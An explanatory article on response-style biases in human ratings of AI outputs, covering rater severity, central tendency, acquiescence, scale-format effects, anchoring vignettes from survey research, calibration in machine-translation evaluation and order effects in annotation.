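# Response-style biases in human ratings of AI outputs

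## What response styles are and how ratings are used in AI

A response style is a person's habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever they are rating. For example, some people score everything harshly, and others rarely leave the middle of the scale. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied these habits since the 1930s, mostly in questionnaires about attitudes and personality. The habits now also matter for artificial intelligence, because developers train chatbots on human ratings of chatbot answers, evaluators use such ratings to rank systems, and experts assign probabilities to what future systems will do.

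Suppose three raters (people who score, label or compare outputs) score a single chatbot answer. They use a Likert item, a question with a few ordered points to choose from, here 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and give 3, 4 and 6. They may disagree about the answer because one of them spotted an error that the others missed. But they could also hold the same opinion of it, if the first rater scores everything low, the second gives 4 whenever a choice is hard, and the third had just read a dreadful answer that made this one look good by comparison. The mean is 4.33 either way, and telling the two situations apart requires more scores from the same raters. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown point out in *Response biases*, a review chapter for test designers, that a generous rater and a good performance look alike until the rater has scored several things.

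### The main response styles

Severity is a rater's tendency to score everything lower than other raters do, and leniency is the tendency to score everything higher. Wetzel and colleagues classify both as biases that arise only when people rate something other than themselves, as they do when scoring a chatbot.

Severity is always relative to some reference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) illustrates this with automated judges, language models that score outputs in place of a person. The judges marked 977 Portuguese-language exam essays, and their severity differed by up to 219 points. That spread and the order of the judges stayed the same when each judge was compared with the average of all the judges instead of with the human scores. The human scores mattered only for saying that a judge was harsher than people. Researchers can therefore rank raters by severity without knowing the correct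 scores, but they need those scores to call a rater too harsh.

Central tendency is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. In their 2013 literature review, *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas split it into choosing the exact midpoint and avoiding the two ends. Both habits pull averages towards the middle and shrink the differences between items. Extreme responding is the opposite habit of using the ends of the scale heavily, so that on a seven-point scale a mild liking becomes a 7 and a mild dislike becomes a 1.

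Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. It arises only when raters are asked whether they agree with a statement, such as "This answer is helpful", and it is clearest when the same person also agrees that "This answer is of no use". It raises average agreement and makes unrelated statements look related, because the same people agree with all of them.

Halo effects and careless responding are easy to confuse with response styles. A halo effect occurs when a rater likes one feature and scores the others higher because of it, for instance by giving fluent prose a higher score for accuracy. Careless responding is inattention without a preference for any part of the scale, so it adds mostly noise.

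### Hedging, satisficing and honest uncertainty

Hedging means giving a safe, noncommittal answer, such as the midpoint, "slightly better" or 50%, instead of the judgment one holds. A rater who thinks an answer is bad but gives it a 4 to stay out of trouble is hedging. A rater who gives the same 4 after weighing the answer and finding it middling isn't hedging, nor is a forecaster who says 50% because the evidence is evenly balanced, since both are correctly reporting their judgment.

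A common cause of hedging is satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer to save effort. A tired or bored respondent who leans one way takes the midpoint because it is quick to choose and easy to defend. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a nationally representative survey, omitted the neutral midpoint because its researchers expected satisficing to be common on topics that make people uncomfortable.

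Effort only partly explains middle answers. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith report a 2008 survey in which interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked anyone who chose the "neither/nor" option whether they had an opinion right in the middle or no real opinion. The vast majority had no real opinion, and the researchers call their answers face-saving "don't knows". The wording makes such answers easy to give, since "neither agree nor disagree" is true of a person who has never thought about the matter. Moving these answers into the "don't know" category changed the results significantly.

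The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so the share of hidden "don't knows" is probably lower where people know the subject. There is also contrary evidence from Malhotra and colleagues (2009), who asked people at the midpoint which way they leaned and found that using their answers did not make the measure more valid, according to *Middle alternatives revisited*. This suggests that most of these people were not hiding an opinion, although they may still have been hiding that they had none.

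AI ratings are hard to interpret when the rater lacks the knowledge to judge. A person who cannot tell whether a legal summary is accurate may give it a 4, which is then averaged as if it meant "moderately accurate". *I have to pick a percentage now*, a study of how respondents arrive at "moderate" and "don't know" answers, describes the meaning of moderate answers as indeterminate. To find out whether a 4 reflects a moderate judgment or a lack of knowledge, a researcher has to ask the rater or look at how the same rater behaves elsewhere.

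### A simple model of a rating

A short equation holds most of these habits:

rating = personal offset + personal slope × latent quality + carry-over × previous rating + noise

Latent quality is the unobserved quality of an output that the ratings are meant to measure. The offset is the rater's severity or leniency, and a negative offset lowers every score by the same amount. The slope is the number of points by which a rater's score rises when quality rises by one. A slope below 1 produces central tendency, and a slope above 1 produces extreme responding. Carry-over is the effect of earlier items on the current rating. A positive coefficient pulls the rating towards the previous one (assimilation), and a negative coefficient pushes it away (contrast). With a coefficient of 0.1, an answer rated after a 7 gets 0.6 points more than the same answer rated after a 1. Noise is everything else that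 affects the rating, including slips and moods.

Suppose three answers have true qualities of 2, 4 and 6, and carry-over and noise are zero. A harsh rater with an offset of −1 and a slope of 1 scores them 1, 3 and 5. A central rater with a slope of 0.5 around the midpoint of 4 gives each answer a score of 4 + 0.5 × (quality − 4), which simplifies to 2 + 0.5 × quality. This rater's offset is therefore 2, and the scores are 3, 4 and 5.

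| Rater | Offset | Slope | Quality 2 | Quality 4 | Quality 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Harsh | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Central | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Extreme | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

All four raters put the answers in the same order, but mixing their scores can mislead. Suppose two chatbots each produce answers of quality 2, 4 and 6. If the harsh rater scores the first chatbot and the central rater scores the second, the first averages 3 and the second averages 4, a one-point gap caused only by the difference between the raters.

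Adding one point to the harsh rater's scores would fix this comparison but not others. If both chatbots gave only answers of quality 6, the harsh and central raters would both score them 5, and adding a point would make the raters disagree. If both chatbots gave only answers of quality 2, the raters would differ by two points, and adding one would only halve the difference. The central rater also understates progress. When a system's average quality rises from 4 to 6, that rater's scores rise by only one point.

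The usual remedy is to collect more ratings and average them, which works well against noise. If the noise in each rating is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1. Personal offsets also tend to cancel when there are many raters, some harsh and others lenient. But averaging does not remove an offset that all raters share, so if everyone in the pool scores a point too low, even the mean of 10,000 ratings is a point too low.

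Collecting more ratings from the same people reduces random noise but not the error from their offsets. If five raters each score 200 answers from one system, and their offsets have a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging the 1,000 ratings reduces the noise to about 0.03 points. The error from the offsets stays at about 0.45 points because it depends on the number of raters.

The equation is a simplification. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and it ignores the limits of the scale, which prevent the harsh rater from giving a 0 to an answer of quality 1. It also assumes that each answer has a single level of quality. When one rater prefers brevity and another prefers detail, the equation counts their disagreement as noise, though neither has made a mistake.

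### How large and how stable response styles are

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. It is substantial within that field but applies to ratings of AI outputs only by analogy. In *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp used large representative samples of consumers from 11 countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that, in this study, controlling for response styles reduced the correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness from 0.40 to 0.20. The correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which have no obvious connection, fell from 0.28 to 0.02, because nearly all of it had come from people who tick high numbers everywhere.

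Studies of people rating other people are closer to the AI case. Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, pooled 79 studies that separated the influence of the raters from that of the people rated. On average, raters accounted for 37% of the variance in the ratings.

Ignoring response styles does not always do much harm. Wetzel and colleagues describe a simulation in which they built extreme responding into the data and then analysed the data as if it were absent. The estimates of people's true positions were not substantially worse. The harm depends on how an analyst uses the ratings. Response styles are more likely to distort comparisons between groups with different habits than a ranking within one group.

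People's response styles are partly stable over time. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart, with no items in common, and found an important stable component in acquiescence, its opposite, midpoint responding and extreme responding. In *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues (2016) used a German panel study and found that lasting personal differences explained on average between 49% and 59% of the variance in extreme responding and acquiescence at any one time. A good part of the variance still depended on the occasion, so if raters of AI outputs behave similarly, an offset estimated last year is a useful but rough guide to a rater's scores today.

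In a Belgian sample that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, demographic variables explained only 1.4% to 8.3% of the variance in response styles, depending on the style. Findings on age and gender conflict across studies. Differences between countries are more systematic. In another study in their review, country characteristics explained about 63% of the variation between countries in acquiescence and about 75% of that in extreme responding. These figures describe national averages and are of little use for predicting how any one person responds. A company that has one system scored in one country and a rival system in another still risks the shared offset described above.

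According to the same review, people answering in a second language choose the midpoint more often, and agree or choose the ends of the scale less often, than people answering in their native language. Many raters of English-language chatbots are presumably working in a second language.

### What the scale itself changes

Some of what looks like a rater's personal habit comes from the format of the rating scale. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) randomly assigned 1,207 Dutch-speaking men on a Belgian internet panel to one of eight formats. The scales had four, five, six or seven points, with verbal labels either on every point or only on the two ends. The table shows the share who agreed with one item, "I would like to try this product".

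| Points on the scale | Labels on the ends only | Labels on every point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.3% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| 6 | 44.2% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 27.3% | 42.7% |

Part of this is mechanical, since people who would have chosen the midpoint must pick a side on a scale with four or six points. Labeling the intermediate points of the seven-point scale doesn't force such a choice, but it still raised agreement by 15 percentage points.

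To measure the styles themselves, Weijters and colleagues added 21 statements on unrelated subjects. Somebody who agrees with most of them is showing a habit more than a set of opinions. The researchers scored each person's leaning towards agreement as

ln((number of agreements + 1) / (number of disagreements + 1)),

so that a person with 14 agreements and 6 disagreements gets ln(15/7), or about 0.76, and a balanced person gets 0. Labelling every point raised this score and reduced extreme responding, and so did adding a midpoint. Offering three grades of agreement instead of two reduced extreme responding and left the leaning towards agreement alone. Not every study agrees on that last effect. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite work that found no change in extreme responding between 5 and 11 points, possibly because those scales had labels on the ends only.

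The experiment also gives a reason for caution about dropping the midpoint to stop satisficing. Weijters and colleagues included pairs of opposed statements, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand", and counted how often a person agreed with both or disagreed with both. This happened in 57% to 65% of cases on the scales without a midpoint, compared with about 10% on the fully labelled five-point scale and 38% on the seven-point scale with labelled ends. Nearly all the contradictions were double disagreements. Without a neutral option, respondents who had no opinion of the brand seem to have disagreed with both statements, which made their answers worse.

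Whether to label every point on a scale depends on how the scores will be used. In a second experiment, 226 British respondents rated how much they liked various activities on a five-point scale and estimated the percentage chance that they would do each one within two weeks. Liking explained an average of 47% of the variance in those estimates when only the ends of the scale were labelled, compared with 36% when every point was. Weijters and colleagues therefore recommend labelling only the ends in studies that relate one variable to another, and labelling every point when reporting plain averages or percentages, because readers then need to know what a 4 meant. Training a model on scores resembles the first use and publishing a league table resembles the second, though nobody in these experiments rated AI outputs.

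Researchers disagree about how many points a rating scale should have. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) draws on 88 publications. Some favour five to seven points, some seven to ten, some eleven, and a few find no difference. The type of question helps explain the disagreement. For agree–disagree statements, data quality stops improving beyond five points, while questions that name the property directly, such as "How good or bad is your health?", can benefit from seven to eleven. Direct questions also gave better measurements overall and avoid the pull towards agreement. An evaluator would therefore do better to ask "How accurate is this answer?" than to ask whether raters agree that "This answer is accurate".

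DeCastellarnau reports studies in which offering a "don't know" option changed data quality and others in which it did not. Many survey methodologists object that the option loses answers people could have given. This objection is weaker for technical ratings, because a rater who cannot check a proof cannot give a useful score. The British interviews suggest that without a "don't know" option, such people choose the midpoint, and their answers cannot be distinguished from genuine midpoint ratings.

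### Three uses of ratings in AI

The first use is training. Developers collect people's scores, or their choices between two answers, and train a model, called a reward model, to predict them. The chatbot under training then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human raters see only a small share of the answers the reward model scores, so any habit it learns from their ratings also affects its scores for the many answers they never see.

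Rater offsets distort training when they correlate with some feature of the answers. If harsh raters scored most of the long answers in a batch, a reward model fitted to the raw scores would learn to score long answers lower, and the chatbot would learn to be brief. Having raters choose between two answers avoids part of this problem, because a rater's offset applies to both.

Ratings are also used to evaluate finished systems. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a typical recent study, five raters judged every turn that a model produced in a conversation. They rated how similar each turn was to a reference turn, using a five-point scale for content and a three-point scale for style, and answered yes or no to whether it was reasonable. The researchers chose these scales partly by trial and error. Participants in the pilot studies found a five-point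 scale confusing for style, and raters struggled to say consistently which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers concluded that forcing this comparison added noise and lowered agreement between raters.

Human ratings often serve as the baseline against which AI systems are compared. For example, researchers commonly validate an automated judge by checking how well its scores agree with human ratings. If the human raters are lenient or stay near the middle of the scale, a judge that reproduces those tendencies will look accurate.

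The third use is forecasting, in which people give a probability or a date for something AI has not yet done. The same equation applies if the forecaster's actual belief replaces latent quality. Forecasters have response styles too, such as habitually naming early dates or falling back on 50%. The elicitation format, which is the form the answer must take (a percentage, a "1 in X" chance, a year), corresponds to the labels and midpoint of a rating scale. Forecasts are harder to check than ratings, however. An evaluator who doubts a score can have more people rate the same answer, but a forecast about 2040 can't be compared with the outcome until then.

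## Shared example cases in surveys: political efficacy in China and Mexico

To measure an offset that people in one country share, researchers can have them and people in another country rate the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues did this in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004) for political efficacy, which is people's sense of how much influence they have over their government.

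The data came from pilot surveys for the World Health Organization from June 2002, which covered 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. The public dataset, *mexchn*, has only 371 Chinese respondents with valid responses, according to its documentation. Interviewers asked how much say people had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, on a scale from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say).

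The Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. This was odd, because Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in an election widely seen as free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Perhaps the two groups meant different things by "some say".

To find out, interviewers also had people rate the say of five invented characters on the same scale. All five lack clean drinking water. From most say to least, as the researchers ranked them:

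- Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties.
- Jane thinks it futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could act but have put industrial development first.
- Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

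King and colleagues call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. The name refers to fixing a scale in place, not to anchoring bias. Moses has the same amount of say whoever is rating him, so if Chinese respondents systematically give him a higher number than Mexican respondents do, the difference must come from how the two groups use the scale.

Comparing each self-rating with the respondent's ratings of the vignettes reversed the result, and Mexicans came out as having more say in politics than the Chinese. In China, 40% of respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

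### The simple correction

The simple version of the method replaces each self-rating with its place among the same person's vignette ratings. Three vignettes give seven possible places: below Moses (1), level with Moses (2), between Moses and Jane (3), level with Jane (4), between Jane and Alison (5), level with Alison (6) and above Alison (7). In general, J vignettes give 2J + 1 places.

Suppose two respondents give these ratings:

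| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Alison | 5 | 4 |
| Own say | 3 | 2 |
| Place among the vignettes | between Moses and Jane | level with Jane |
| Recoded value | 3 | 4 |

B has more say than A, even though B rated their own say lower. A thinks Jane has more say than A does, while B feels level with Jane, and Jane is the same in both interviews. B's self-rating is lower because B uses the scale more strictly.

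The recoding needs no statistical model, but it loses information when ratings tie. If B had given both Moses and Jane a 2, B's own 2 could be recoded as anything from 2 to 4. King and colleagues also treat vignettes that a respondent ranks in an unexpected order as ties. The recoded values show only order, so the 40% of Chinese respondents who rated themselves below Moses all get a 1, however far below him they are. Every respondent also has to rate every vignette, which makes the survey longer and more expensive.

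### The statistical correction

The second version estimates people's thresholds, the points where they draw the lines between categories. King and colleagues illustrate this with age. If a survey asked people only whether they were children, young adults, middle-aged or elderly, a 45-year-old might answer "elderly" in a country with low life expectancy and "middle-aged" in the United States.

For political efficacy, the model assumes that each person has an actual level of say on a continuous scale and perceives it with some random error. Four thresholds divide the scale into five intervals, one for each answer, and the person gives the answer whose interval contains the perceived level. Both the actual level and the thresholds may depend on country, age, sex and education. The first threshold is a weighted sum of these characteristics. Each later threshold equals the one before it plus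 the exponential of another weighted sum. Because the exponential is always positive, the thresholds stay in order.

High Chinese self-ratings could come from having more say or from lower thresholds, and self-ratings alone would fit both explanations about equally well. The vignettes separate the two because the model gives each vignette the same level for all respondents and applies each respondent's thresholds to both the vignettes and the self-rating. If Chinese respondents give the vignettes higher answers than Mexican respondents do, their thresholds must be lower.

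A simplified version without random error fits the equation given earlier for a rating (offset plus slope times quality). If the lower of two vignettes is defined as 0 and the upper as 1, then

actual level = (self-rating − rating of lower vignette) / (rating of upper vignette − rating of lower vignette).

The subtractions cancel the offset, and the division cancels the slope. Suppose the answers of quality 2 and 6 in the earlier table of raters serve as vignettes. The answer of quality 4 then gets (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 from the harsh rater and (4 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 0.5 from the central rater, although their raw ratings were 3 and 4.

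In the real data, King and colleagues first fitted a standard model with the same thresholds for everyone. Being Chinese rather than Mexican raised the estimated level of say by 0.670, in units of the standard deviation of the random error. When the thresholds could vary, the estimate became −0.364, meaning that Chinese respondents had less say than Mexican respondents. Both standard errors were below 0.1, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for either estimate. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 units lower in China, so Chinese respondents needed much less say to call it "little" rather than none. The estimated levels of the vignettes fell in the expected order, from 1.284 for Alison to 0.621 for Moses.

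The statistical version is cheaper to run because only a sample of respondents has to rate the vignettes. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes but found that two or three well-chosen ones gave much of the benefit. However, the model predicts thresholds from a person's characteristics, so two Mexican men of the same age and education get the same thresholds even if one is habitually harsher. It therefore corrects for differences between groups but not for individual habits within them.

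The Chinese–Mexican result is convincing mainly because it matches what is known about the two political systems. King and colleagues ran a more independent check on eyesight, surveying 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Respondents rated how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road, and a random half also took an eye-chart test. The Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision on the chart. In the standard model of the self-ratings, the two countries barely differed (0.013 units, standard error 0.053). After the vignette correction, the Chinese respondents were worse by 0.463 units, which is the same direction as the chart result. The two scales differ, so the comparison can't confirm the size of the correction.

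### Two assumptions and their tests

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters apply a higher standard to themselves when deciding what counts as "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of political efficacy, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections.

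King and colleagues encountered a failure of the second kind when they considered describing a healthy person as one who can run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa told interviewers that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

Formal tests came later. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) used a survey in which older people in England rated their own cognition (memory and concentration) and mobility, along with three vignettes for each. The survey also had more objective measures, including nine cognitive tests, a timed walk and questions about specific tasks such as climbing stairs. The analysis covered 1,782 people for cognition and 1,280 for mobility.

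To test response consistency, the researchers estimated people's thresholds twice, once from the vignettes and once by comparing self-ratings with the objective measures. The two sets should have matched, but they didn't for either cognition or mobility. For instance, people under 65 who weren't working reported more cognitive difficulty than their test scores predicted but weren't similarly strict when rating the vignettes. This would be expected if some of them were justifying not having a job, but the same pattern didn't appear for mobility.

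This test can also fail because the objective measures miss some real differences in health, which the researchers would then mistake for differences in thresholds. They therefore added a weaker test that compares only the distances between thresholds and still works if those measures are incomplete. It again rejected response consistency for mobility but not for cognition.

Researchers can test vignette equivalence, the assumption that everyone understands a vignette the same way, without objective measures. In one mobility vignette, Robert tires after walking a kilometre. In another, Tom's swollen legs make it an effort to walk around his home. If everyone understands both descriptions alike, the perceived gap between Robert and Tom can't depend on the reader's education or wealth. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that gaps between vignettes did vary with such characteristics, and rejected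 the assumption for both mobility and cognition. Yet more than 93% of respondents put the vignettes in a consistent order, so agreement about the order is weak evidence that people see the same levels.

Bago d'Uva and colleagues also checked whether an imperfect correction was still better than none. In their data, correcting the self-ratings with vignettes made them slightly worse. Their correlation with the objective measures fell from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility.

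In defence of the method, the same researchers point out that their tests are very demanding and that many users only want to know the direction of a bias. For both cognition and mobility, the vignettes moved the estimated effects of age and employment in the same direction as the objective measures did. The vignettes moved the estimated effect of ethnicity in the opposite direction, but that result is fragile because only about 1% of the sample was not white.

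Other 2011 studies summarised by Bago d'Uva and colleagues also had mixed results. Vonková and Hullegie found a similarly disappointing result for cognition in European data, but not for mobility. Van Soest and colleagues found that vignettes brought self-reports of drinking closer to an objective measure. Drinking and recognising someone across a road are both narrower subjects than cognition, which suggests that vignettes work better when the question is concrete.

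The wording and order of vignettes may also matter. Bago d'Uva and colleagues recommend replacing vague phrases such as "often makes mistakes" with specific activities and frequencies, because respondents can differ as much in how they interpret "often" as in how they interpret the scale's categories. King and colleagues advised asking for the self-rating first. Hopkins and King later found that putting the vignettes first made the corrected answers more likely to show the expected relationships with respondents' social characteristics, possibly because the vignettes gave respondents a common idea of the scale.

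### Fixed outputs that every rater scores

The equivalent for AI ratings is a small set of outputs that every rater scores along with their other work. If a rater scores the set half a point lower than other raters do, an evaluator can add half a point to that rater's other scores.

Response consistency should be easier to achieve here than in surveys. Raters have no personal stake in the answers they score, and they can't treat the fixed outputs differently if those look like all the others. Equivalence is harder to achieve, since a lawyer would see a fixed answer with a subtle legal error as poor, while a rater who misses the error would see it as good. Correcting for the second rater's apparent leniency would then lower their scores even on subjects they understand well.

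No published study appears to have tested this method on human ratings of chatbot answers or on the data that train reward models. The closest case is in machine translation, where Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, had professional translators score how well translations between English and 14 other languages preserved meaning, on a five-point scale. Each language needed different raters, so a high average could mean good translations or lenient raters, an ambiguity similar to the one in the China and Mexico surveys.

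All the translators therefore scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a machine translation into English and a human one. Licht and colleagues had chosen pairs that earlier raters agreed on and that covered the whole range of quality. If the agreed average was 3.0 and a rater gave 3.2, the rater was 0.2 points too lenient. For the final results, they calculated one correction for each language's group of raters and applied it to all of that group's scores.

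The shifts changed the rankings. For translation into English, Slovenian fell from 4.88 to 4.47 and Bulgarian rose from 3.70 to 4.19. Portuguese, which the researchers expected to be among the easiest languages, moved from fifth place to second, though only 0.01 points ahead of Hindi. Across both directions of translation, the scores' correlation with an automatic score based on overlap with human translations rose from 0.797 to 0.854. A version that also adjusted the slope, using scores for human translations as a second fixed point, had a slightly lower correlation of 0.839.

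This is encouraging but not conclusive, because no one knows the true quality of the translations, and Licht and colleagues call the automatic score "notoriously meaningless". They also acknowledge an objection that amounts to doubting response consistency. Raters compared two English sentences in the shared set but sentences in two languages in the real task, and a rater might be strict in one task and lenient in the other.

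A shared set also shows which differences between raters a shift can't correct. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, analysed data from a 2022 translation competition in which all the raters for a language pair scored the same set of about 100 translated segments from 0 to 100. One rater never gave a score below 52. Another used only five different scores, all from 83 to 87. Some stayed close to the marks on the slider, in effect using a scale with only a few points.

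Knowles and Lo suggest using the shared set to standardise scores, which means subtracting a rater's mean from each score and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. The competition sometimes did this separately for each batch of work, so a rater who got a batch of bad translations had those low scores raised as if the rater had been harsh. In extreme cases, the rank correlation between a rater's original and standardised scores fell to 0.76. Calculating the mean and standard deviation from the shared set avoids this error because every rater has scored the same material.

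However, standardising can't change the shape of a rater's score distribution or how the rater ranks the translations, and raters often disagreed about the ranking. The median rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.14 for English to Chinese to 0.48 for English to Czech. The method also takes up a larger share of raters' work when they do little else. The 17 English-to-Japanese raters completed a median of only four further batches each, while the eight English-to-Chinese raters completed a median of 18.

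Fixed outputs are useful only if raters can recognise their quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested this with automated judges, using answers known to be correct or incorrect to mark the two ends of a five-point scale. Without the right answer to refer to, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the researchers supplied the right answer, the gap grew to 3.30 points, and the researchers used these informed ratings to set the scale. Human raters who can't check an answer may also struggle to tell correct from incorrect, and an evaluator could mistake this difficulty for severity.

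## How earlier items change later ratings: translation scores and hate-speech labels

Fixed outputs can correct a habit that affects all of a rater's scores, but they do little about carry-over, because the pull towards earlier items (assimilation) or push away from them (contrast) changes from one item to the next.

The gambler's fallacy is another order effect that looks much like contrast. A rater who has answered "no" four times in a row may feel that a "yes" is due, even if the earlier items haven't changed the rater's view of the new one.

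### Assimilation in translation scores

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured carry-over in an existing set of translation ratings. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, had rated how well Spanish-to-English machine translations kept the meaning of a human translation, using a slider from 0 to 100 that started at the midpoint. At least 15 workers scored each of the 12 batches of 100 sentence pairs, and everyone scoring a batch saw its sentences in the same order.

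Each batch contained 70 ordinary machine translations and 30 items for checking the workers: damaged translations, human translations and repeats. A careful worker should score a damaged translation below the original and give a repeated translation similar scores each time. Mathur and colleagues used these checks to sort the workers into good, moderate and rejected groups.

They standardised each worker's scores and then fitted the equation

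current score = constant + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × average score of the current translation + noise.

The average over workers is a proxy for latent quality. The table shows β₁, the carry-over coefficient, for the whole batch and for each third of it.

| Part of the batch | Good workers | Moderate workers | Rejected workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.192 |
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
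| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

Every coefficient is positive, which indicates assimilation: scores moved toward the previous score. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher went with a current score 0.03 standard deviations higher. The coefficient for rejected workers was six times as large, and their scores depended much less on the translation itself (β₂ was 0.256, compared with 0.741 for good workers). People who barely read the sentence have little to base a score on except the slider's previous position.

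A positive coefficient doesn't prove that one item influenced the next. If a worker is lenient for ten minutes and then harsh for ten minutes, neighbouring scores will resemble each other anyway. Mathur and colleagues checked whether scores rose or fell with position in the batch and found no significant trend, but this check would miss changes in leniency that differ from worker to worker.

Good workers' carry-over from earlier items dropped by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of the batch, but rejected workers' carry-over showed no such drop. This suggests that the good workers were learning as they rated, probably by settling on what a 40 or an 80 meant.

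### Two estimates of its size

Mathur and colleagues also grouped the translations by whether the previous one had scored low, middling or high. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. For a rater whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 4.5 points on the slider. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had just read the same sentence.

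These gaps are larger than the coefficient implies. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the bottom third, so a coefficient of 0.030 should produce a gap of less than 0.07.

One reason for the difference is that the regression misses carry-over that all workers share. Suppose a very good translation raises every worker's score for the next sentence by 0.1. The average score for that sentence also rises by 0.1, so the regression counts the increase as better quality. It can detect carry-over only where workers scored the previous sentence differently. If half of the variation in scores was common to all workers and half was individual, the regression would estimate a true coefficient of 0.06 as about 0.03. A true coefficient of 0.06 would also produce a gap of about 0.13, much closer to what Mathur and colleagues found.

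The grouped comparison has a different weakness: it ignores the quality of the current translation. The 12 batches put only about 400 sentences in each group, so one group may have received better translations by luck. If the sentences' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, luck would typically create a gap of about 0.05, which is unlikely to explain the whole effect but could explain part of it. The true carry-over is probably larger than the coefficient, while the gap could be too large or too small.

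Mathur and colleagues don't expect this bias to change rankings of translation systems much, because the systems appeared in random order and each one followed good and bad translations about equally often. They point out that an organiser could lower a system's score by always placing its output after a bad translation. The bias is a bigger problem for scores of individual translations, because averaging doesn't remove the errors and developers use these scores to train automatic metrics. A reward model trained on scores for individual answers would have the same problem if all the raters had seen the answers in the same order.

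### Contrast in yes/no labels and in relative ratings

The sign reversed in Mathur and colleagues' two yes/no tasks. Workers decided whether a second sentence followed from a first in one task, and which of two events had happened earlier in the other. Ten workers labelled each batch, again in a shared order. Here the researchers had expert labels to control for the correct answer, so the regression could also detect carry-over that all the workers shared.

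Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, giving one answer lowered the odds of giving it again on the next item by 16% in the sentence task and 43% in the event task (logistic regression coefficients of −0.169 and −0.567). Contrast and the gambler's fallacy would both produce this pattern, and they can't be distinguished with these data.

In another dataset, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. The researchers found no significant carry-over for any single emotion. They suggest this may be because six other ratings came between, for example, one anger rating and the next, though the dataset may also have been too small.

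Contrast also affects ratings on a scale. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed 50 people ten circles, one at a time, and asked them to rate each circle's size relative to the whole set, from 1 (the lowest tenth) to 10 (the highest). Half the participants saw five small circles followed by five large ones. The others saw the five large circles twice. The last five circles were the same for everyone, but their average rating was 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second.

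The instructions probably matter. Participants had to judge each circle against a set they hadn't fully seen, so the earlier circles were their main source of information. The translation workers had a human translation to compare with. An evaluator who asks whether an answer is "better than average" should therefore expect more contrast than one who asks how accurate it is.

### Hate-speech labels over a batch of 50 tweets

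Ratings can also shift gradually over a batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for this in 44,550 labellings of 3,000 tweets. Their 908 raters, all living in the United States, each read 50 tweets and said whether each one contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Overall, they labelled about 30% of tweets hateful and 56% offensive.

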